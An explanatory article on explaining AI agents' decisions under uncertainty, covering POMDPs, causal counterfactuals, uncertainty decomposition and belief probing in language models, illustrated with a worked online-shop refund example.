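# Explaining the decisions of AI agents under uncertainty

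## Background: decisions, causes and kinds of uncertainty

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Agents play games, control vehicles and, now that developers connect large language models to software tools, handle customers' orders. Explaining an agent's decision means saying why it acted as it did or what its action caused. Both kinds of explanation involve uncertainty, because the agent acts without knowing everything about its surroundings, and the person who later explains the decision sees only the course of events that took place. Researchers take their models of this problem from two older fields. Decision theory describes what an agent knows and expects, and causal inference describes how the world would respond to a change.

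### The refund case

An online shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent can grant the refund, refuse it, or first check the order record and decide based on that. It grants the refund immediately. A week later, an accountant discovers that the shop had already refunded this order, so the second payment was a mistake.

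Shops and researchers who build test environments for agents both write procedures to prevent such mistakes. The retail rules of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users, require the agent to establish the customer's identity and obtain an explicit yes before it cancels, returns or exchanges an order. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where the agent must confirm that an order is eligible before paying out any money. The refund tool works whether or not the agent has confirmed eligibility, as a real payment system would.

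Someone who asks for an explanation of the lamp refund may want to know why the agent issued it, what it caused, or what would have happened had the agent checked. The first question is about what the agent had read, what it expected and which rule it followed. The second is about the refund's effects, and the accountant can answer much of it from the books. The third is about events that never occurred, which nobody can look up. Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, an agent may have had good grounds for a refund that caused a loss. It may also have carelessly skipped a check that would have changed nothing because the record did not yet show the earlier payment.

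Nor does a good result reveal how the agent reached it. Mohammadi took correct runs of the support desk and inserted one fault into each. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged; a refund of the right amount without the eligibility check was one of them. A language model that judged the runs from the request and the reply alone flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. That looks like partial skill until one turns to the clean runs from which Mohammadi had made them, which the model flagged just as often. With every step in view and an instruction to check each one, the same model flagged all the faults of these four types and none of 100 clean runs. An explanation of a choice therefore has to start from the record of the run. (Scores for how much each input contributed to a model's output bear only on why the agent chose,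 and they have limits of their own.)

### Policies, trajectories and decision processes

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action based on what it has seen. Researchers write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π selects action a in situation s. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of events in one run. In the lamp example, the trajectory consists of the customer's message, the refund, the payment system's confirmation, and the reply.

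The standard model of the surroundings in which a policy operates is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, list its parts:

- a set of states S, here the possible conditions of an order and its claim;
- a set of actions A, here refund, refuse and check;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s;
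- a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state, for instance a penalty for paying twice;
- a probability distribution over the starting state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and a good policy has a high expected return. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, which allows the action the agent took to be compared directly with those it passed over.

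An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. The refund agent did not, because nothing in the customer's message showed whether the shop had already paid. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, handles this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, has the same structure. A language model plays the customer from a list of private facts that the agent never sees, and the agent must learn what it needs by asking or by checking the business records it can access. The agent in a POMDP acts on a belief state, which is its probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. It revises this distribution after each new observation, so checking an order can be worth a step even though it moves no money.

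Classical POMDP methods assume that the transition and observation probabilities are given explicitly. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that agents built on language models generally have no such model; whatever serves as their belief is in the network's parameters and the text of the conversation. An explainer therefore has to estimate the belief state of a language-model agent, whereas it can read a classical planner's from memory.

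### Interventions and counterfactuals

Transition probabilities describe what tends to follow an action, but they are not enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in a run that turned out badly. That requires a structural causal model (SCM), which consists of the variables of interest, unobserved noise terms, a probability distribution over the noise, and one equation per variable that determines its value from its causes and its noise. All the randomness in an SCM comes from the noise, so once the noise is fixed, so is every other variable.

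A small SCM for the lamp needs two noise terms, with invented numbers. Let D be true if the shop has already refunded the order, with probability 0.2. Let L be true if the order record lags behind the payments and would not yet show an earlier refund, with probability 0.25, independently of D. The action is A, and W records whether the case ends wrongly, by paying twice or by turning away a good claim:

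- if A is refund, W is true exactly when D is true;
- if A is refuse, W is true exactly when D is false;
- if A is check, W is true exactly when D and L are both true, since a lagging record leads the agent to pay again.

Suppose also that customers write the same kind of message whether or not the shop has paid them before, so the agent's choice carries no information about D.

An intervention, written do(A = check), replaces the policy's choice with a fixed action and leaves the other equations as they are. Under do(A = check) the chance of a wrong ending is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Under do(A = refund) it is 0.2, and under do(A = refuse) it is 0.8. These figures may differ from the error rates in the shop's logs. If an agent checked only suspicious claims, the logs would show checked claims going wrong unusually often because the claims were suspicious, rather than because of the checking.

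A counterfactual describes what would have happened in this same run, with the same noise, if the agent had acted differently. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it in three steps. The first step, abduction, is to infer the noise from what happened. The agent refunded and the refund was wrong, so D is certainly true, while L keeps its probability of 0.25 because the run provides no evidence about it. The second step, action, sets A to the alternative. The third, prediction, recomputes the outcome with the inferred noise. If the agent had checked, the case would still have ended wrongly if the record was lagging, which has probability 0.25. If it had refused, the case would have ended rightly.

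| Action | Chance of a wrong ending under an intervention | Chance of a wrong ending in this run, given that the refund was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.20 | 1 (observed) |
| Check first | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Refuse | 0.80 | 0 |

The two columns have different uses. Refusing is generally the worst of the three actions, but in this run it would have been the best. A manager who used the counterfactual column as advice would tell the agent to refuse everybody. A manager who used the intervention column to explain what happened with the lamp would overstate what a check could have done, because a check would have failed to stop this payment one time in four, not one time in twenty.

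All the differences between the columns come from abduction. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) observes that without this step, the same procedure answers only an interventional question. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) adds an intermediate case, the "what-if" query, which uses the action taken but not the outcome. It reserves "hindsight" for counterfactuals that use the actual outcome. For the lamp, the what-if answer equals the interventional one because the agent's choice carried no information about D. If the agent had given the refund because of a sign of honesty that the explainer cannot see, the refund would be evidence about the claim, and the two answers would differ.

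The same contrast appears in work on models that predict traffic video. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes direct prediction from a true counterfactual. Direct prediction uses only the shared history and the new manoeuvre, while a true counterfactual also requires the other road users to move as they did in the recorded drive. A model that predicts directly may produce a plausible drive in which the traffic differs from the recording.

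Deng and colleagues explain that one can always rewrite a POMDP as an SCM by turning each chance step into a deterministic function with an independent noise term. The rewriting is not unique, though, because several SCMs may fit the same probabilities.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can in principle reduce it. The usual way to measure them starts from entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an outcome with probability p and its opposite with probability 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

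H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half. If an agent is unsure which of several models is right, its total uncertainty is the entropy of its averaged prediction, and that total splits exactly:

total predictive entropy = expected entropy under each model + mutual information between outcome and model.

The expected entropy measures the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the right model, and serves as the aleatoric part. The mutual information is how much the agent would learn about the outcome, on average, by learning which model is right. It measures how much the models disagree and serves as the epistemic part. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with the formal version of this split that machine learning uses. *Uncertainty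 Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) shows that the expectations become plain averages for a finite set of models.

Suppose an agent is judging a claim against a seller who is new to the shop. It has two models of such claims and gives them equal weight. Under one, the claim is good with probability 0.9; under the other, with probability 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53. If both models instead gave the claim a probability of 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric. An agent that reported only "50% confident" would not distinguish the two cases, even though, according to its models, finding out what kind of seller this is would reduce its uncertainty only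 in the first.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question both terms of this measure and the assumption that total uncertainty should split into a sum. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several complaints, including that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. In the seller example, an agent with no idea which probability is right might spread its weight evenly over every value from 0 to 1. Its averaged prediction is again 0.5, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, about half the figure for the agent undecided between 0.1 and 0.9.

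*An Isotropic Approach* recommends splitting variance instead of entropy. The aleatoric part is then the average of p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of p across models. For the two models of the seller, these are 0.09 and 0.16. The paper claims that this version avoids the faults of mutual information. It does no better on this test, since the evenly spread agent gets an epistemic score of 0.08, again about half the score for the two models. Both scores are best read as measures of disagreement among the models that somebody chose to include.

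The line between chance and ignorance also depends on the chosen models. When the customer wrote, the shop either had or had not already refunded the lamp. A model that reads only customers' messages must still treat a prior refund as a matter of chance, with probability 0.2. If all customers write alike, further messages will not reduce this uncertainty, but checking the order record can. Lin and colleagues make the same observation about unreliable tools. At a given step, a tool's errors are noise to the agent, but the agent can sometimes reduce that noise by asking again or consulting another source. They argue that the agent's response should depend on the source of the uncertainty. It should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and search when a fact is missing, but a single confidence score cannot distinguish these cases.

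The decomposition is also difficult to apply in practice to agents built on language models, because it needs a distribution over models and a deployed language model has one fixed set of parameters. Lin and colleagues note that calculating with that single model sets the mutual information to zero, so any uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge is counted as noise in the task.

### What the agent did not know and what the explainer does not know

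When the agent issued the refund, it did not know whether the shop had already paid, but the accountant does. An explanation of why the agent issued the refund has to use the information the agent had, under which a double payment had a probability of 0.2. Someone who objects that the order had obviously been refunded before is judging the agent by the accountant's knowledge. Explaining what a check would have done does require the accountant's knowledge, because the wrong outcome is part of the evidence about this run.

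The explainer faces other kinds of uncertainty. There is statistical uncertainty because the figures of 0.2 and 0.05 would in practice come from a limited number of past claims, so the true rates may be somewhat higher or lower. Causal uncertainty remains even if the rates are exact, because different equations can produce the same rates. Suppose the shop's records never lag, but for one good claim in sixteen they wrongly show a refund that belonged to another order, so an agent that checks turns the customer away. Checking still goes wrong in 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05 of cases, and the other two rates don't change either. But under these equations a check would certainly have stopped the second payment for the lamp, whereas under the earlier equations the probability was three in four. An audit of how the shop keeps its records could show which equations are right, but a larger log of actions and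 outcomes could not, because each claim receives only one action.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) treats both uncertainties together. In its motivating example, a different dose at one step appears to prevent a bad outcome in a sepsis treatment model learned from data. But the different dose might not help the patient under other transition probabilities that the data also support, or under another SCM with the same transition probabilities.

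One of their experiments shows how the two contribute. In a small grid-navigation task, they computed lower and upper bounds on the return that an optimal policy would have earned in runs where a worse policy had acted. The bounds averaged 183 and 398 when estimated from 10,000 simulated runs, 241 and 389 when estimated from a million, and 249 and 387 when computed from the exact probabilities. The extra data moved the bounds most of the way to the exact ones. More data of this sort cannot narrow the remaining gap between 249 and 387, which comes from causal uncertainty, plus some slack because the method bounds each transition separately.

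### Robust explanations

An explanation is robust if it stays true under every model in a stated set of models compatible with the evidence. Testing an explanation against many possibilities is older than its use for AI agents. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to the situations that the person asking considers possible. The outcome must hold in all of them. The proposed explanation must be a cause of the outcome in every such situation where it is true, and no part of it may suffice alone. The person must also not already know whether it is true. For example, an accountant who knows that the agent skipped the check learns nothing from being told so, but might learn something from being told how far the records lag.

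Few everyday explanations hold in every situation, and Halpern and Pearl allow for partial ones. They measure the goodness of a partial explanation as the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. For someone who accepts the first set of equations for the lamp and does not know what the agent did, "the agent did not check" explains the double payment with a goodness of 0.75. The explanation fails in situations where the record was lagging and a check would have changed nothing. In Halpern and Pearl's definition, a cause must be a plain fact about variables in the model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) generalises the definition so that beliefs can also be causes, which is necessary for answers such as "it refunded because it believed the customer".

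The more possibilities a claim must hold under, the weaker it has to be, as the lamp example shows. If the explainer considers only the first set of equations, it can claim that a check would have prevented the double payment with probability 0.75. If it considers every SCM that reproduces the same rates, it can claim only that the probability is at least 0.75. Checking goes wrong in at most 0.05 of all cases, and even if all of those fell among the 0.2 where a refund goes wrong, they would make up a quarter of them. If the rates themselves are uncertain, say 0.15 to 0.25 for refunding and 0.03 to 0.07 for checking, then in the worst case checking would also have gone wrong in 0.07/0.15, or about 0.47, of the cases where a refund goes wrong. The explainer can still claim that a check would more likely than not have prevented the payment, but not that the probability is at least 0.75. If the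 data left open an error rate of 0.15 for checking, the explainer could claim only that a check might have helped.

Considering a larger set of settings can also make an explanation longer. In an example from *Mathematical Explanations* (2024), lightning or a dropped match explains a forest fire on its own if either would be enough to start the fire in every setting considered. If the set also includes settings where the fire needs both, only the two together explain it.

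Extra assumptions restore some of the precision. Lally and colleagues report that without them their bounds tend to be loose, or even to run from 0 to 1, and that the looseness compounds over successive steps. They therefore exclude SCMs that behave in ways they consider unintuitive, such as those in which observing an outcome makes it less likely in the counterfactual. Each exclusion narrows the bounds but adds an assumption that critics of an explanation can dispute.

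## Explaining a choice by what the agent believed and expected

When an agent keeps a belief state and picks the action with the highest expected value, the calculation of those values explains its choice. Anyone who has the belief, the payoffs and the relevant probabilities can repeat the calculation, or change the numbers to see which parts of the explanation depend on the agent's exact belief.

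### Updating a belief

After taking an action a and receiving an observation o, an agent revises its belief in two steps, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out in their standard form. Let b(s) be the probability the agent gave to state s before acting. The prediction step allows for changes in the state:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The correction step applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each state by Z(o | s′, a), the chance of that observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

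b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) b̄(x).

Suppose the refund agent has read a customer's message and gives the claim a probability of 0.7 of being valid. (This number and the payoffs below are invented, and they replace those of the earlier lamp example.) The agent can check the order, and the check is right 90% of the time for valid and invalid claims alike. Checking doesn't change the claim, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.7. If the check comes back "valid", the new belief is

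0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95.

If it comes back "invalid", the new belief is 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21.

The prediction step matters when the state can change without the agent acting. If colleagues pay one in ten valid claims overnight, an agent that waits until morning has to lower its belief that a claim is valid and unpaid from 0.7 to 0.63 before it reads any new evidence. Chattopadhayay and Halder left this step out of an earlier version of their algorithm, so the beliefs it computed were wrong whenever the state could change.

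In a POMDP, the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for the best choice, so an explanation based on the agent's belief can be tested. If a polite message and a rude one leave the agent with the same belief about the claim, 0.7, the agent should treat the two customers alike. If it checks the rude customer's order but pays the polite customer, its belief about the claim cannot be the whole explanation.

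### The refund case in numbers

Refunding a valid claim is worth 10 to the shop, and refunding an invalid one is worth −40. Refusing a valid claim is worth −10, and refusing an invalid one is worth 0. A check costs 1. The expected value of an immediate action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the belief:

- refund: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5;
- refuse: 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 = −7.

A check earns nothing by itself, so its value comes from what the agent does afterwards. The general rule for a POMDP is the Bellman equation,

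V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ],

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and b′ is the belief after observation o. Here γ can be 1, because a check takes only a moment. The check comes back "valid" with probability 0.66. The agent then refunds, which at its new belief is worth 7.73. With probability 0.34 the check comes back "invalid", and the agent refuses, which is worth −2.06. So the value of checking is

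−1 + 0.66 × 7.73 + 0.34 × (−2.06) = 3.4.

The agent checks because checking has an expected value of 3.4, while the alternatives have −5 and −7. The same numbers help explain an agent that refunds immediately, as the one in the lamp case did. That agent had a stronger belief, used different payoffs, or did not act on what it believed, but we can't tell which from the action alone.

### Which explanations survive a different belief

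The 0.7 is an estimate, and the evidence may support anything from 0.6 to 0.8. If p is the probability that the claim is valid, the expected values are 50p − 40 for refunding, −10p for refusing, and 12p − 5 for checking and following the result.

| Belief that the claim is valid | Refund | Refuse | Check | Value of the check before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −10.0 | −6.0 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
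| 0.67 (two thirds) | −6.7 | −6.7 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.70 | −5.0 | −7.0 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.0 | −8.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Checking is the best action for any belief between about 0.23 and 0.92, which covers the whole range, so "I checked because I was unsure" is a robust explanation. The ranking of the other two actions is less stable, because refunding is better than refusing only when the belief is above two thirds. Suppose the agent adds, "and if the order system had been down, I would have refunded." This claim is true at a belief of 0.7 but false at 0.6, so an explanation that relies on it is not robust.

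The check's accuracy is also an estimate. Checking remains the best action over the whole range of beliefs as long as the check is right at least 71% of the time. With a less accurate check, an agent with a belief of 0.8 should refund immediately. Because every expected value here is linear in p, testing the two ends of the range is enough. Interval MDPs extend this test to longer runs, which have many uncertain probabilities at once.

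The last column of the table is the value of information, which is the expected value of the best action with the information minus the expected value of the best action without it. At 0.7, the agent can expect 4.4 with a free check and −5 without one, so it should be willing to pay up to 9.4 for the check. If the check were always right, the agent could pay every valid claim and refuse every invalid one, for an expected 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 12 more than without a check. The actual check is worth 2.6 less than that because it makes errors.

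"I checked because the result could change what I did, and a mistake would have been expensive" is a more accurate explanation than "I was unsure." Entropy is highest at a belief of 0.5, where the check is worth 7, but the check is worth most at two thirds, where the agent has no preference between refunding and refusing. At 0.95 the agent is still a little unsure, but the check is worth nothing because even a result of "invalid" would lower its belief only to 0.68, and it would still refund.

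### Turning the parts of a POMDP into sentences

Few customers or managers want to read a table of expected values. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote a sentence template for each part of a POMDP, which a robot fills in from its model while it is running. Their robot scouts buildings for gunmen and chemicals and tells a human teammate whether each building is safe. The same templates would work for the refund agent:

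| Part of the POMDP | What fills the template | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | the chosen action | "I will check the order first." |
| State | the belief, 0.7 | "I am 70% confident that this claim is valid." |
| Transition probabilities | the chance of an outcome, weighted by the belief | "If I refund now, there is a 30% chance that we pay a claim we do not owe." |
| Observation | the latest observation | "The customer reports that the lamp arrived broken." |
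| Observation probabilities | the error rate of the check | "The order check is wrong 10% of the time." |
| Reward | the sign of the expected reward for each goal | "A refund now could lose us money. A check will delay the customer a little." |

None of these sentences explains the check by itself. A confidence of 70% could justify refunding, refusing or checking, depending on the payoffs. The sentence about the error rate stays true whatever the agent believes about this claim, but the two that cite 70% and 30% are false if the right confidence is 60%.

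Wang and colleagues tested whether such sentences help by recruiting 220 people online. Each person ran three simulated missions with one robot. Some robots were always right, and others had a faulty camera that missed gunmen. Each robot either gave its verdict alone or added the readings of two sensors, the readings of three sensors, or its confidence. With the faulty robot, people completed 52% of missions when it gave only its verdict, 43% when it added two sensor readings, 94% when it added three, and 97% when it added its confidence. With two sensor readings, people didn't know what to do when the camera showed nothing, whereas the third sensor, a microphone, let them cross-check the camera. With the robot that was always right, none of the explanations made a statistically significant difference.

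The comparison has some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the two successful kinds of explanation in a second round, after the first had shown little effect. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had worked with robots that gave explanations. Still, excluding 18 people could not account for a rise from about half the missions to nearly all of them.

The confidence sentence helped people decide when to trust the robot, but it didn't explain the robot's decisions. Nobody could have learned from it how the robot had reached its verdict, or that the faulty robot's camera was broken. Yet people who saw only this sentence from the faulty robot rated their understanding of its decisions at 5.5 out of 7, against 3.7 for people who got no explanation. Wang and colleagues call this concerning.

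### Answering "why not?"

People often ask for an explanation because they expected the agent to do something else. They want a contrastive explanation, which is an explanation of why the agent made one choice rather than another. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) let the user propose the alternative and then compare what each policy is expected to achieve.

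They do this with features, which are the countable things that earn or lose reward. The feature expectation of a policy π, starting from belief b₀, is

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(bₜ, aₜ) ],

where φ lists how much of each feature occurs at step t. If each feature has a fixed weight, the value of the policy is the sum of the weights times the feature expectations. This separates how much of each thing a policy brings about from how much anyone cares about it. In the refund case it looks like this:

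| | Valid claims paid | Invalid claims paid | Valid claims refused | Checks | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | −40 | −10 | −1 | |
| Refund at once | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Refuse at once | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | −7 |
| Check, then follow the result | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1 | 3.4 |

If a manager asks, "Why didn't you just refund?", the agent can answer that for every 100 claims it checks, the shop turns away 7 valid customers but pays only 3 invalid claims instead of 30. A manager who thinks the shop should never turn away an honest customer can then challenge the weight of −10 without disputing the agent's facts. Checking reduces the number of invalid claims paid by 90% whatever share of claims is invalid, so that part of the answer doesn't depend on the agent's belief.

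Kraske and colleagues tried the method in two search-and-rescue simulations. A robot with a limited battery moves over a grid, looking for a target. At first every cell is equally likely to hold the target, and a noisy sensor gives hints when the robot is close. The robot also earns small rewards for visiting cells that a person has marked.

In the first case, the robot found the target in a corner without visiting the marked cell. A user looking at the finished run might ask why it didn't go to the marked cell first and then straight to the target. The user's path would have been better in that run, with a discounted reward of 334 against the robot's 270, but the user drew it knowing where the target was. Averaged over all the places the target might have been, the feature expectation for finding it was 0.731 under the robot's policy and 0.296 under the user's path. For the marked cell,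 the feature expectations were 0.036 and 0.684. Finding the target was worth 500 and visiting the marked cell 3, so the expected value was about 366 for the robot's policy and 150 for the user's path.

A feature expectation discounts later events, so it reflects how soon something happens as well as how often. Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the user that the robot's policy finds the target about twice as often as the user's path. That wording is fair here. The published rewards fit a grid of 25 cells and a discount factor of 0.95 per move. The user's path crosses 9 of those cells, so it finds the target 36% of the time, which discounting reduces to 0.296. The robot's policy must find the target at least 73% of the time. The same wording would be wrong in a task where one policy only found the target sooner.

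In the second case, the user asks why the robot didn't visit the most valuable marked cell. It couldn't, because the battery would not have lasted for the trip there and back. Kraske and colleagues cut the user's path off where the battery rule would have ended the run, then compared the shortened path with the robot's policy. The policy scored 0.550 for finding the target and the shortened path 0.241. The feature expectations show the answer only as a pair of zeros for that cell, so someone who knows about the battery has to supply the reason.

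Kraske and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming that they treat the user's path as a fixed list of moves. A real rescuer would change course after a promising sensor reading. The method therefore compares a policy that reacts to observations with one that can't, which may make the user's idea look worse than it is. They also leave translation into plain language to future work, and they would like explanations that anticipate confusion so that the user need not draw a path. They did not test the explanations on people. Any comparison of this kind is also limited because it uses the agent's belief. A rescuer with good reason to expect the target near the marked cell will not accept an average over all cells, and the answer to "why not?" is then that the rescuer and the agent hold different beliefs.

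### Giving a language model an explicit belief

All of these methods need a model with explicit probabilities, which agents built on language models usually lack. Chattopadhayay and Halder supply one with their Belief-State Engine, a short separate program that stores a task's transition and observation probabilities and performs the two-step update after every observation. At each step, the program writes a new prompt containing a fixed description of the task and the current belief, as a list of states with their probabilities. The language model names an action from this prompt alone, without the record of earlier actions and observations.

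This design narrows down what could have caused an action. Only the belief in the prompt changes from one step to the next, so if the action changes too, the cause must be the belief or the randomness in how the language model generates text. An explainer could also rerun the model with 0.6 or 0.8 in place of 0.7 and see whether it still chooses to check.

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on Tiger, a standard POMDP puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening has a reward of −1 and points to the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door has a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door has a reward of −100. After one reading, the agent's belief that the more promising door is safe is 0.85. Opening it has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again for −1. After two readings that agree, the belief is 0.97, and opening the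 door has an expected reward of about 6.7.

When the language model GPT-4o saw only the latest reading, it opened a door on its first turn in all 40 trials and survived 32 of them. It did the same when it kept a running summary of its beliefs in words. With the engine, it listened an average of 1.45 times before opening a door and succeeded in 38 trials.

The gain from 80% to 95% is less secure than it looks, because it amounts to six trials. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the engine with the same settings on 25 trials, it succeeded in 84%. They write that only the engine's confidence interval for the average return excludes zero, but the interval they report, −4.41 to 8.24, includes it. On a larger task, a simulated attack on a computer network with 64 hidden states, the intervals for all three methods overlapped heavily, and the agent with the verbal summary had the highest average.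 They also ran fewer experiments than their abstract describes. For lack of budget, they compared the engine with two of six planned baselines, ran three of ten planned ablations (tests that remove or change one component) and skipped a replication on a second model.

One of those ablations is better evidence of what drove the action than any of the success rates. Chattopadhayay and Halder switched off the correction step in Tiger, so the belief stayed at one half whatever the agent heard. In 23 of 25 trials, the language model then kept listening until time ran out. The ablation changed the belief directly, and the model acted as it would if it were maximizing expected value. This does not show that the language model computes expected values, and the guarantee that Chattopadhayay and Halder prove for their design does not ensure that the model chooses well. The belief is also only as good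 as the probabilities that somebody entered into the engine.

### Reading beliefs from a network's activations

For many tasks, nobody can write those probabilities down. Other researchers look for beliefs that a network has formed by itself. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. Predicting the next symbols as well as possible requires keeping a belief over the hidden states, which researchers who built the process can calculate exactly.

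Shai and colleagues recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the calculated beliefs. One of their processes has three hidden states, and the possible beliefs about them form a fractal inside a triangle. The map recovered this fractal from the 64 activations in the network's final layer. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fractal disappeared.

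A network might produce such a pattern just because it predicts the next symbol well. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues used a second process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which predict the same next symbol and differ only about later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation a fit accounts for) of 0.95. They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The network therefore represented differences between beliefs that matter only for later symbols. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

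Later studies ran that kind of test by changing the activations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly available language models prompts of 20,000 symbols, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on such data. Late in the prompt, linear maps recovered the beliefs from the activations with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with an unrelated one, the model's predictions became much worse, so the belief does affect what the model predicts. They had selected processes that the models predict nearly optimally, so the high R² applies to favourable cases. They also found that activations in the middle of a network often contained enough information for better predictions than the model made, which means that some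 of what a researcher can read from a network does not reach its output.

In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers studied transformers that hold separate beliefs about interacting agents. When they took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into the network, the network predicted how that sequence continued almost as well as an unaltered network predicts the continuation of its own sequence. This supports the counterfactual explanation that the network would have made those predictions if it had held that belief.

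Beliefs about ordinary text are harder to change one at a time. *Stories in Space* (2026) read beliefs from the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it read stories. Altering the model's activations to raise its belief that a character was sad often also raised its belief that the character was angry. If the output changes after such an intervention, researchers therefore can't be certain which belief was responsible. With one of the paper's methods, changing a single layer had no effect because later layers corrected the change, so a failed intervention is weak evidence that a network ignores a belief.

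### Whether the belief drives the action

In these studies the networks predicted text. An agent also has to choose, and Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, examined how beliefs relate to choices. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, walk through a text maze in which it must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model sees the whole maze, so any false belief about its position comes from misreading the map. Okcu and colleagues estimated its beliefs from its activations and inferred how much it valued each position from its own moves. From 3,194 decisions, they calculated how much value the model's moves lost compared with the best possible ones, and split this expected regret in two:

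expected regret = belief-action gap + expected value of perfect information.

In the refund case, suppose the agent believes the claim is valid with probability 0.7, has no way to check, and refuses. Refusing is 20 worse than refunding if the claim is valid, and is the best action if it is invalid, so the expected regret is 0.7 × 20 = 14. Of this, 12 is the value of perfect information calculated earlier, which even an agent that chose optimally would lose by not knowing whether the claim is valid. The other 2 is the belief-action gap, because refunding was better by 2 in expectation given the agent's own belief. An explanation that cites this belief can account for the 12, but the 2 needs another explanation, such as a failure to act on the belief.

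When Okcu and colleagues let the model reason before it moved, the belief-action gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but the beliefs they could read from its activations became vaguer. In states they had not used to fit their estimates, they identified the model's position correctly 35% of the time before the reasoning and 13% after it. So the moves improved without any sign that the model had a clearer picture of the maze. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values, which predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of the fall in the gap may reflect the values' better fit to the moves.

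Other evidence in the study doesn't depend on the inferred values. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to ask which move it preferred and what it believed about the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its answers about the maze changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in only 14 of those cases. They also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it. It would be false to explain such a move by saying that the model thought the way was clear, though that explanation sounds natural.

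The text of the reasoning influenced the model much more strongly. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from that decision and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. Adding one sentence that declared the model's second choice correct changed its preference in every case where its confidence was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where its confidence was 0.95 or higher. Adding a neutral sentence changed its preference in about 10% of cases.

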